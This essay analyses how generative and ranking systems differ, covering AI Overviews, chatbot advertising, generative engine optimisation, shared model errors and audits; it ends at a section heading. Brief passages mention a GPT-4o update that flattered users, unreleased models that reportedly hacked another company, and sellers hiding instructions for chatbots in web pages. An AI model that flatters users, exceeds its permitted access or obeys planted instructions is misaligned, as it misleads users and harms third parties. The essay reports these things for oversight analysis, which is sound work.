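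Either people are each sending many more messages than in 2025, or OpenAI is counting a lot of practical advice as search. The second seems likely because, according to ClawBeat, OpenAI defines search as any request that people would once have taken to a search engine. A narrower definition would probably put ChatGPT's share well below a fifth.

Time spent is harder to compare because OpenAI's reports count messages, not minutes. If writing a message and reading the reply took three minutes, 26 messages a week would take about 11 minutes a day. The typical internet user spent about two hours and twenty minutes a day on social media in early 2025, according to surveys by the research company GWI. Even if the ChatGPT estimate were several times too low, social media would still take more time. However, feeds are designed to hold people's attention, while a chatbot that answers a question in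 one minute may serve its user better than one that takes ten.

The gap in revenue is also wide. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost all of it from advertising that software selects, and Google Search and related services earned nearly as much. If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paying users paid the $20 monthly price of Plus, subscriptions would bring in $6 billion a quarter. This estimate is rough because some subscribers pay less and others pay ten times as much, and OpenAI also sells its models to businesses. On these figures, Meta earns about $18 a quarter from each daily user, and OpenAI earns about $5 in subscriptions from each weekly user.

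## Systems that both rank and generate

By late 2026, Google Search and ChatGPT each combined ranking and generation. Google was generating answers above its search results, and OpenAI was running an auction to choose the advertisements below ChatGPT's answers. Classifying Google Search as a ranking system and ChatGPT as a generative one is therefore convenient but incomplete. Products like these can be used to test whether the distinction is still useful and what it should depend on.

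### Summaries in search

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that appear at the top of some results pages. Google explains in its advice to website owners that a model first turns the question into several related searches, a step called query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google's ordinary ranking systems find pages for the searches, and the model then writes an answer from those pages and links to some of them. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation.

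Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States over 40 days that spring. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Xu and colleagues infer that Google selects sources for overviews separately. Query fan-out, in which Google runs several related searches for one question, might be enough to explain the gap, since a page can rank first for a related search such as "best herbicides for lawns" and not appear in the results for the original question. Under either explanation, users can't tell from the visible results which pages the model had to choose from.

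The cited websites were, on average, more credible than the ordinary results. But Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. They found that 4.1% of the claims conflicted with their sources and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so one or two would fall into these groups. A claim without support in its source may still be true. Claims from credible websites were not noticeably more likely to match their sources, so better ranking alone would not fix these mismatches.

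### What summaries do to clicks

When a search engine generates a summary alongside its ranked results, people may have no reason to visit other websites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

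These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference. Google is much more likely to show a summary when the search is a question, and someone who asks when a war ended may not need to visit a website anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same percentages and adds statistical models, but makes no causal claim.

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks and randomly assigned them to groups. For one group of 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A control group of 396 used Google as usual. When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't, a reduction of 38%. Searches led to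 no such clicks 72% of the time with the overview and 54% of the time without it.

The two groups behaved almost identically on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came entirely from overviews at the very top of the page. Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches in the experiment, which implies that they reduced clicks across all searches by about 15%. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen reported a slightly larger reduction per affected search, 39.8%.

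The extension did not measurably change how people rated their searches afterwards. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take traffic from publishers without a measurable benefit to users. That may be too harsh, because over 95% of the participants in the two groups hadn't noticed any change or weren't sure, and a survey after two weeks could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search. The researchers also sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many in this group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so at least some users strongly preferred a list of results.

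The effect on particular websites is less certain. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates the effect on Wikipedia, one of the sources that summaries cite most. Xu and colleagues give its result as a fall of about 15% in traffic to English articles. However, Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a fall of about 5% in visits from search engines and adds that Google disputes this measure. The two figures may come from different drafts or measures.

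Google says that half of the websites appearing daily in its AI search features get a higher click rate there than in search overall. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) checked a small, unrepresentative set of websites and found that most did not get a higher click rate in the AI features. Neither comparison shows how many clicks a website would have received if Google had shown no summary.

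Clicks on Google's own advertisements did not measurably change in the experiment, but they were so rare that it could have missed a small effect. According to Xu and colleagues, at least half of the pages cited in overviews carry advertising, so publishers often lose revenue when they lose a click. Letting publishers opt out would not solve this, because a summary written from other websites would still appear above their links. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) writes that an American judge refused publishers an opt-out in 2025 for lack of evidence, and argues that regulators elsewhere now have that evidence.

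### Recommenders built like language models

Meta's Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) predicts how people will respond to advertisements but, despite its name, doesn't write them. It learns to make these predictions much as a language model learns to predict the next word, and Meta calls the design "LLM-inspired". Meta used thousands of processors to train it on advertisements and on records of how people respond to them and to ordinary posts. The records include facts such as each person's age and location, and histories of up to thousands of things they have viewed or clicked.

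GEM is too large to score every advertisement each time someone opens Instagram, so Meta uses it to train hundreds of smaller models that do the ranking. In one method, called distillation, a small model learns to reproduce GEM's predictions. Because those predictions may be out of date, another component first corrects them with recent data on what people did. The smaller models still rank advertisements that advertisers supplied.

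Meta reports that GEM increased advertisement conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2025. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. Meta doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The figures measure success for advertisers and don't show whether people who bought more were glad they did.

Some recommenders are closer to language models than GEM is. In 2023, researchers at Google described one that gives each product a short code made of several tokens, then generates the code of the next product to recommend, one token at a time. This is technically generation, but a code is useful only if it matches an existing product, whereas a chatbot's sentence can be useful even if no one has written it before.

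### Advertisements in chatbots

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that within 200 days the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That is about $250 million a quarter, less than half a percent of what Google Search and related services took in between July and September. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

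*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) collects what companies had published about such systems by May 2026. A ChatGPT advertiser supplies a title, some text and a web page, and bids for views or clicks. An auction then picks an advertisement, mainly by how well it fits the conversation. The advertisement appears below the answer with a label, and OpenAI says it does not influence the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets the conversation before the auction. The advertiser, rather than this model, writes the advertisement.

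Other companies handle advertisements near generated text differently. Microsoft's Copilot introduces an advertisement with a passage explaining how the advertisement relates to the conversation. Google can place advertisements above or below an AI Overview and, in some countries, inside it. Anthropic has said its chatbot Claude will carry no advertisements. Qiu and Mei found no company that openly auctioned a place in the generated text itself.

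Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, describe how a generative model could include advertising in its answers. When someone asks for the best running shoes under $100, the software would fetch both ordinary sources and sponsored material and give them to the model, which might then discuss a new company's shoe alongside established brands. Wu and Bao call the result a generative advertisement, as opposed to a static one that looks the same to everyone. A regulator can check a static advertisement once, but the wording of a generative one changes with every conversation, so a misleading version may be hard to reproduce. Sponsored answers could also bias the model if its developer later used people's ratings of them as training data.

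People don't reliably recognise this kind of advertising. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 participants, compared chatbots with no advertisements, unlabelled ones and labelled ones. The chatbots with advertisements promoted products an average of 7.87 times per conversation. Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised that they were advertisements. About half of the participants whose chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon said they had not noticed it. These results don't apply directly to ChatGPT, which keeps advertisements separate from its answers, but they suggest that a small label would do little to help users recognise advertisements if OpenAI began to put them in the answers.

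Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between what a system recommends with a commercial intervention and what it would otherwise have recommended:

influence = P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

Here *x* is a product, *u* the user's preferences, *c* the context and *π* the intervention, while ∅ means no intervention. If a chatbot would recommend a shoe in 10% of answers without payment and 25% with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. The intervention need not name the shoe. A chatbot could stress the importance of cushioning, which is that brand's strength, or send the user directly to a particular shop. Software can already detect inserted advertising text quite well, but a payment that only changes the emphasis leaves no such text to detect.

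### Feeds of generated video

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and watching such videos. A user typed a description, a model generated a clip, and the user could post it for others to watch or adapt. A recommender system then chose clips for each viewer. OpenAI said Sora's recommender could use what people had liked and, unless they opted out, their ChatGPT history.

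Generation and ranking happen at different times in such a feed. A clip is already finished when it reaches a viewer, just like a video shot on a phone, so the company can check it beforehand or remove it from every feed at once. Wu and Bao make the same distinction in advertising, where they count an advertisement that AI made in advance as static. If a feed generated a new clip for each viewer on the spot, nobody could check the clip before the viewer saw it.

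Generated video can change the effects of ranking. A feed of filmed clips is limited to what people have filmed, but a model can produce endless variations on whatever recently held viewers' attention. The recommender's weaknesses would then affect what people make as well as what they see.

### Attempts to influence generated answers

Sellers can also try to influence an answer without paying the company that runs the chatbot. Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results, a practice called search engine optimisation. The newer version, which aims at the text of generated answers, is generative engine optimisation, or GEO. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a position paper, break it into two tasks. The seller needs text *b* that the search step will find and text *c* that will improve the product's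 place in the answer:

choose *b* to maximise the average of Sim(*q*, *b*)

choose *c* to maximise the average of *U*(*q*, *t*; *C*(*q*))

The averages cover the questions *q* that people might ask. Sim measures how closely the text matches a question, *C*(*q*) is the set of pages the model reads, and *U* is the resulting gain for the product *t*.

Suppose a maker of office chairs hires a GEO company. The company uses a language model to write passages that match many questions, such as "best chair for back pain", and adds reasons to prefer this chair. It posts the passages on websites that chatbots often cite, such as Reddit, then keeps asking the chatbots about chairs to see what worked. Sellers can do this honestly, with accurate information that is easy to find, but some invent statistics and endorsements or hide instructions for the model in a page. Wen and colleagues mention a case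 in China in which chatbots allegedly recommended fictitious products.

Wen and colleagues worry mainly that a small change can have a large effect. If a model reads only the top five pages, a page that climbs from sixth to fifth goes from having no influence to possibly supplying the recommendation, whereas in an ordinary list it would only move up one line. They also reworded 30 questions and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Google models. The websites the Google models cited changed every time. The test was small, and answers can vary even when someone repeats the same question, so the rewording may not explain all of the change.

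They also object that commercial influence goes unlabelled, and that researchers have studied an easier problem than the one GEO companies face. Of the five academic methods they compare, four were tested only offline, and all five assumed that the model would read the seller's text. GEO companies have to get their text found first, and they measure success by live chatbots' answers.

Wen and colleagues want chatbots to explain why they chose their sources and offer an alternative set. Outsiders could ask the same questions on a schedule and record which websites and products appear, at an estimated cost of $50 to $300. Companies would also label answers that rely on sources with clear commercial markers, such as links that pay a commission.

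One objection is that citations already let people check an answer. Wen and colleagues reply that citations show which sources the model used but not which ones it passed over. Another objection is that labels will often be wrong and make people distrust accurate answers. Wen and colleagues would therefore label only the clearest cases. This reply is weaker, because a seller who hides a payment leaves no marker to find, so the labels would fall mostly on sellers who disclose theirs. Better filters for unreliable pages wouldn't remove the problem either, since promotional text can be accurate.

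Google plays down the threat, telling website owners that many GEO tricks don't work on its search features, that planting insincere mentions of a product is less useful than it seems, and that mass-producing pages to manipulate its answers breaks its spam rules. Google has an interest in discouraging these tricks, and its advice covers only its own products. But because its summaries depend on its ordinary ranking systems, two decades of work against search spam should give them some protection.

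### Three ways to draw the line

A rule for generative systems needs to define which systems count as generative. The definition could be based on the model's architecture, whether the output is new, or what the system does for the user.

| Product | Architecture | New output | What it does for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overview | Generative | Generative | Writes an answer and chooses its sources |
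| GEM | Generative | Ranking | Chooses an advertisement |
| Advertisement below an answer | Generative | Ranking | Chooses an advertisement |
| Advertisement woven into an answer | Generative | Generative | Gives advice and promotes a product |
| Feed of generated video | One model of each kind | Generative | Makes clips for some users and chooses clips for others |

Architecture is the worst basis for classifying these systems. It groups GEM with chatbots because their internal designs are similar, although a person who sees an advertisement on Instagram cannot see that similarity. If a law required companies to test generative models for false statements, there would be nothing to test in GEM, because it makes no statements. GEM is more likely to cause harm by showing a job advertisement to fewer women than men. Conversely, a law that defined recommender systems by their usual design in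 2020 could stop applying as soon as a company replaced its ranking model with a language model.

A better test is whether the output is new. This correctly separates GEM and ChatGPT's labelled advertisements from AI Overviews, and it is easy to apply because an inspector can check whether the text existed before the user's request. But an overview involves both selecting sources and writing text, and the test covers only the writing. A rule based on it would address unsupported claims but not how Google chose the sources, which matters to every publisher it left out. For a video feed, the same rule might require a label on each clip but would not cover a recommender that keeps teenagers watching late into the night.

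The best test for classifying a system is what it does for the user, provided that regulators apply the test to each function separately. Under this test, an AI Overview both writes text and selects sources, while a video feed is a generative tool for people who make clips and a ranking system for people who watch them. An advertisement woven into generated text counts as advertising, whereas under a test based on whether the output is new, it would count only as more generated text. European regulators face a version of this classification problem with chatbots that search the web.

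This test has drawbacks too. Some products would have to meet two sets of rules, and companies would have a reason to describe their products in whatever way put them under the lighter set. A product's function can also be harder to observe than whether its output is new. If a chatbot recommends a shoe, the user sees what looks like advice, and the company's records may be the only way to tell whether someone paid for the recommendation.

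## Whether wider use raises the need for oversight

The last premise of the 2021 argument is that the spread of generative systems makes auditing and oversight more necessary. This doesn't follow from the number of users alone. Billions of people have used pocket calculators, and hardly anyone thinks calculators need a regulator. To get from wide use to oversight, the argument needs four further claims:

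1. At a given error rate, more use means more harm.
2. When many products share a model, their errors coincide.
3. Users and competitors won't correct these errors unaided.
4. Outside inspection would.

### More answers, more mistakes

The first claim is a multiplication:

harmful actions per day = answers per day × error rate × share of wrong answers that people act on

In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day. A little over a quarter, or roughly 700 million a day, asked for practical guidance. If 5% of the advice given in response was wrong in a way that mattered, and people acted on one in a hundred of those wrong answers, the result would be 350,000 harmful actions a day. A chatbot with a thousandth of the use and the same rates would lead to 350 a day.

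Real error rates depend heavily on the question. For the New York Times, the startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model. Major models failed 57% of the time on financial questions, according to *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026).

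News reports used the Oumi result to estimate how many wrong answers Google's overviews give. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) gives tens of millions an hour, and Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, about 600 million a day. Google handles around 14 billion searches a day, so Chandler's figure assumes that about half of them produce an overview. In the sample of trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected, only 13.7% did, which would mean about 170 million wrong answers a day. The test questions also came from SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI designed to be hard for language models, so the overviews may be more accurate on ordinary searches. Google says the study has "serious holes". More importantly, the harm from generated answers is only how much worse they are than the ordinary results, and Oumi, as The Decoder points out, didn't check whether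 people would have found better answers there.

The share of wrong answers that people act on is the least certain number. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes a survey by the comparison service Uswitch in which 18% of British adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. This figure can't be used directly in the formula because it counts people who have ever done so rather than answers. PBS News' *take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain of salt* (2026) cites a survey in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com, the company behind that survey, sells access to professionals, so it has an interest in the result.

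Experiments give better evidence that people follow wrong answers. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* reports on five of them, in which 3,132 participants had to recall small visual details from films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Those who received wrong advice from an AI gave correct answers a third as often and were more than twice as confident. However, few people remember such details or have much reason to care about them, so they may defer less to an AI on questions about their own health or money.

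Wrong answers increase in proportion to use only if the error rate stays the same, and error rates fall. The error rate of AI Overviews fell from 15% to 9%, which would offset a two-thirds increase in use. But ChatGPT's daily messages grew almost sixfold in the year to mid-2025. An error rate of 5%, for example, would have had to fall below 0.9% over that year to keep the number of wrong answers constant.

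Wider use increases good advice as well as bad, so a large amount of harm doesn't show that a product does more harm than good. But more harm makes inspection more worthwhile, because testing a model costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion. If an audit found a fault behind 1% of the harmful actions in the example, fixing it would prevent 3,500 of them a day at the large company and three or four at the small one.

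### Ten employers and one model

The second claim is about who the mistakes harm. Suppose a million qualified people all apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 5% of them.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| People with at least one | about 401,000 | 50,000 |
| People with ten out of ten | almost certainly none | 50,000 |

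If ten employers each wrongly reject 5% of applicants and make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten wrongly reject the same person is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they share a model that gives each applicant the same result every time, the chance is one in twenty. Even if only a tenth of each employer's mistakes came from a flaw common to all ten, about one applicant in 200 would still be wrongly rejected by every employer.

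The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that this concentration makes arbitrary decisions wrong. In their view, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the people he turns away, because they can apply elsewhere. Software can learn equally arbitrary rules, and may reject every applicant from a college because the few graduates of that college in its training data happened to be bad employees. When many employers use such software, the same people lose access to a large part of the job market for no good reason. This can happen even if the software passes the usual tests of fairness between groups, because the people it excludes may not share a legally protected trait. Creel and Hellman therefore propose adding some randomness to the decisions, so that the same people aren't rejected every time.

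In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how employers choose. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Someone whom every algorithm ranks second can still get no job if each firm has a different favourite. On this view, the table above is misleading because it leaves out that an employer who rejects one candidate will give the job to another.

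This is a good reply for jobs, though it leaves open whether it is fair for people to miss out on a job because of one model's quirks. It doesn't work for things that aren't scarce. If every chatbot gives the same wrong answer about a drug interaction, nobody else gets a right answer as a result. The argument from shared errors is therefore stronger for generated answers than for hiring, the example most of the literature uses.

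### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Shared models can also make decisions worse on average, even if each firm chooses sensibly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person. A firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

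Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The human evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires, calculated with the Mallows model, a standard formula for how likely each ranking is. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm.

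| A firm's own choice | Rival uses a person | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and average 1.236. They would have averaged 1.241 if both had kept their evaluators. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With separate evaluators, it gets a new assessment, which may identify a good candidate whom the first evaluator missed.

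Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm with this effect, under two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. But the effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough.

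The loss in the example is less than half a percent. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) worked out how large it can get in a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. Firms that pursue their own interests achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided the rankings are more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Systematic bias weakens this guarantee gradually, and it disappears only if the bias can be arbitrarily strong.

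Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 theorem, now thinks monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. He and Hedden accept that several different algorithms contain more information than one equally good algorithm. They note that a vendor could in principle combine them into one that does at least as well, although they aren't sure this is practical.

### How often models make the same mistakes

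Companies can buy models from several developers, which would make errors less widespread if the models failed on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was only about two percentage points higher when the models came from the same company. More accurate models agreed more, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, which the 33% baseline does not account for.

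Forecasting avoids the problem of tempting options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation *ρ*, they are worth this many independent ones:

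*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the group was slightly less accurate than one copy alone.

Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the study was too small to rule it out, and these forecasters were much better than the models. The models were also old by late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be more alike if the pattern Kim and colleagues found holds.

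Part of the similarity comes from training that is meant to improve the models. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from ten developers choose between pairs of invented job applicants. All ten models rejected the same applicant in 5.6% of cases before the final stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, and in 17.3% afterwards. The models had become better at matching skills to jobs, so some of those applicants were presumably the weaker candidates. But they had also become less likely to choose older people, and the rate of unanimous rejection ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups.

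The best evidence from real decisions is about hiring software that doesn't generate anything. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about four million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played short online games, and the software compared their play with that of current employees. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software rejected 4% for all ten, more than chance would predict. When the researchers simulated wider applications, people had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that didn't share one vendor, and total rejections were about as common as chance predicts.

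Monoculture can therefore arise without foundation models or content generation, but foundation models can spread it further because one model can serve employers, doctors and schools at the same time.

### Why competition leaves some errors alone

Competition corrects some mistakes. Google had good commercial reasons to improve its overviews, and it did. But a company competing for customers has little reason to focus on errors its rivals also make.

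*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial systems over three years. In a test on spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If the failures had been independent, all three systems would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how far systems fail the same people by this ratio of observed to expected shared failures.

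When one of the systems in the study improved, only 10% of its gains came on cases that all its rivals got wrong, even though these made up 27% of the cases on which it could have improved. In one year, Amazon's software for judging whether a review is positive corrected 303 mistakes on one dataset, each of which at least one rival had already got right. Shared failures may be harder to fix, although Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling photographs of faces that all three systems had misread.

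Users can't be relied on to find the remaining errors. Oumi could not confirm 56% of the newer overviews' correct answers from the linked pages, so even a careful reader often could not have checked them. Job applicants have even less influence, because the vendor's customer is the employer. Someone the software rejects ten times may never learn that the rejections have a common cause.

### Audits that reassure too easily

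The hiring study also shows that outsiders can find disparities that a company's own researchers missed. Researchers at pymetrics had combined all the applications and found no racial difference large enough to raise concern under American guidelines, which set a threshold of 80% of the highest group's success rate. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%. The guidelines apply to individual jobs, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues checked each position separately. They found that about a tenth of the positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black candidates.

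Anyone who relied on the vendor's analysis would have been wrongly reassured. Goodman and Trehu call this "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, and argue that a bad audit can be worse than none because companies can use it to excuse harm it should have exposed. Google once passed an outside privacy assessment covering a period in which it lost several court rulings over its services. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised a favourable civil rights audit but required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read it.

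Even an honest audit may change little. Meta commissioned a civil rights audit, and the resulting 89-page report, released in 2020, was often severely critical. The company said it would adopt only some of the proposals, and nobody had the power to make it do more. Goodman and Trehu conclude that an audit needs to make clear who conducts it, what it covers, why it is done, and what standard it applies.

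An audit that tests each part of a product separately can also miss failures in how the parts work together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an imaginary chatbot that supports employees' mental health. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." One program retrieves earlier messages about deadlines, a second classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model responds to the supposed crisis. As a result, a moment of stress leads to a formal report on the employee's file, though each part might pass its own test. Products that share a model therefore still need to be inspected individually, even though sharing makes inspection more efficient because one discovery can help every product that uses the model.

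These failures are reasons to make audits independent and to give someone the power to act on their findings. They also mean the fourth claim is true of only some inspections. A law that required more audits without specifying their quality could leave people less safe.

### Whether generative systems are easier to watch

A critic could argue that the public release of generative models reduces the need for formal oversight, because it moves people from personalised feeds to chatbots, which are much easier for outsiders to examine. Anyone can ask a chatbot a thousand questions and publish the answers, whereas each user sees a different feed and only the company sees them all.

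Outsiders can easily inspect some of a chatbot's behavior by asking it questions, which is a reason to do more of this. But the answers show only how the model responds to the questions they think of. They don't show what millions of people ask in private, how conversations develop over many turns, or how many people follow the advice. Chatbots have also begun to remember their users and tailor answers to them, so two people who ask the same question may now get different replies.

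Ranking may also do more harm overall. A feed can have a large effect without showing anyone false information. If an app with three billion daily users made one person in a thousand noticeably angrier or lonelier, that would be three million people, and none of them could prove that the feed was responsible. The earlier example had only 350,000 harmful actions, though both numbers are invented. For a regulator with a fixed budget, this is a serious reason to inspect feeds first. Generative models may still need more oversight than before, because people mostly use chatbots in addition to feeds.

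### Public use as a test

Some developers see wide use as a form of oversight, since they can't anticipate every input. Scientists exposed Galactica's invented references within days of its release, and users quickly noticed that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter them. If Meta and OpenAI had kept these models private, the faults might have lasted much longer.

Public use readily reveals faults that show up in a single conversation, but not those that show up only across many, such as a slight preference for younger applicants. It also exposes people to faults when they haven't agreed to be test subjects. That may be acceptable when the fault is a silly article about bears in space, but not when it is wrong advice on medication. Releasing a model in stages keeps much of the benefit and exposes fewer people, provided that someone outside the company can see what the early users found.

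### Why release is a poor trigger

Some of the systems that most need oversight are never released to the public, though the 2021 argument ties oversight to public deployment. The pymetrics software helped decide millions of job applications, but applicants couldn't buy or download it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were internally using models that many of their employees considered too dangerous to release, and unreleased models had reportedly hacked another company. A rule that applied only after release would not have covered any of these systems. It could also reward a company for not releasing its most capable model.

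Release still matters because exposure can then jump from a few hundred people to millions. It is also easy to observe, whereas a regulator may not know that an internal model exists. The better approach is to treat release as one of several triggers for oversight. A system could also come under oversight when it starts to make decisions about people's jobs, credit or health, when many organisations come to depend on it, or when tests show that it could do serious damage even without public users.

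### What is left of the argument

Wider use does not by itself mean that a system needs more oversight. Falling error rates can offset growth in use, and many popular uses of generative models, such as writing birthday poems, carry little risk.

Wider use does make outside inspection more valuable when three conditions hold: mistakes are serious, the people affected can't easily detect them, and many products are likely to share them. Advice about health and money often meets all three, as does automated hiring. Inspection helps only if it is competent and independent and someone can force a correction. The same reasoning applies to ranking systems, and none of it is a reason to delay inspection until a model is public.

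## How an audit of a generative system differs from an audit of a ranking system

An auditor of a ranking system can often compare what the system showed with what it could have shown. The airlines that audited SABRE, American Airlines' reservation software, had their own timetables, so they could prove that a flight was missing from the results. According to Penn Engineering, they also noticed passengers losing their original bookings and ending up on American flights. A chatbot creates its answers rather than choosing them from an existing set, so its auditor has no comparable list of the answers it should give.

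Latanya Sweeney's audit of Google advertisements required searching for 2,184 names, but the results were easy to score because each advertisement either contained the word "arrest" or didn't. On a news website that carried Google's advertisements, the word appeared in 60% of one company's advertisements for Black-sounding names and 48% of those for white-sounding names. The evidence was the difference between the two groups, so Sweeney didn't need to know how often the word ought to appear.

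### Four ways to audit a ranking system

The simplest way to collect evidence is scraping, in which a program sends queries and saves the results. Sweeney's audit used scraping, as did 87 of the 176 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed. Scraping shows what a new user would see, which is enough if everyone gets similar results.

When results depend on the user, auditors can create simulated users, known as sock puppets, whose accounts or browsing histories differ in one respect. *Problematic Machine Behavior* describes an audit by Asplund and colleagues in which simulated white users saw more advertisements for housing, while simulated Black users saw more for predatory rent-to-own programmes. Because the auditors control how the profiles differ, they can be fairly sure what caused the difference in the results, though an invented browsing history may not resemble any real person's.

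Auditors can collect data donated by real users or pay users to run tests, as in 32 of the audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed. These methods show what people actually see, though people who agree to share their browsing may not be typical.

Auditors can also use a platform's own tools. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker bought advertisements for careers in science and technology and set them to reach men and women equally. The platform's reports showed that fewer women than men saw them, apparently because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. All ten audits of this type in the review by Urman and colleagues concerned advertising. Because the advertisements are real, the results are realistic, but the experiment also affects people who never agreed to take part.

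Urman and colleagues found only one audit based on reading code and three that companies had run on their own systems. In one of those three, LinkedIn tested a change to the search tool that recruiters use. The share of searches with a representative mix of men and women rose from 50% to 95%. Outsiders couldn't have tested this change, though they might have measured the original 50%.

### What researchers have audited

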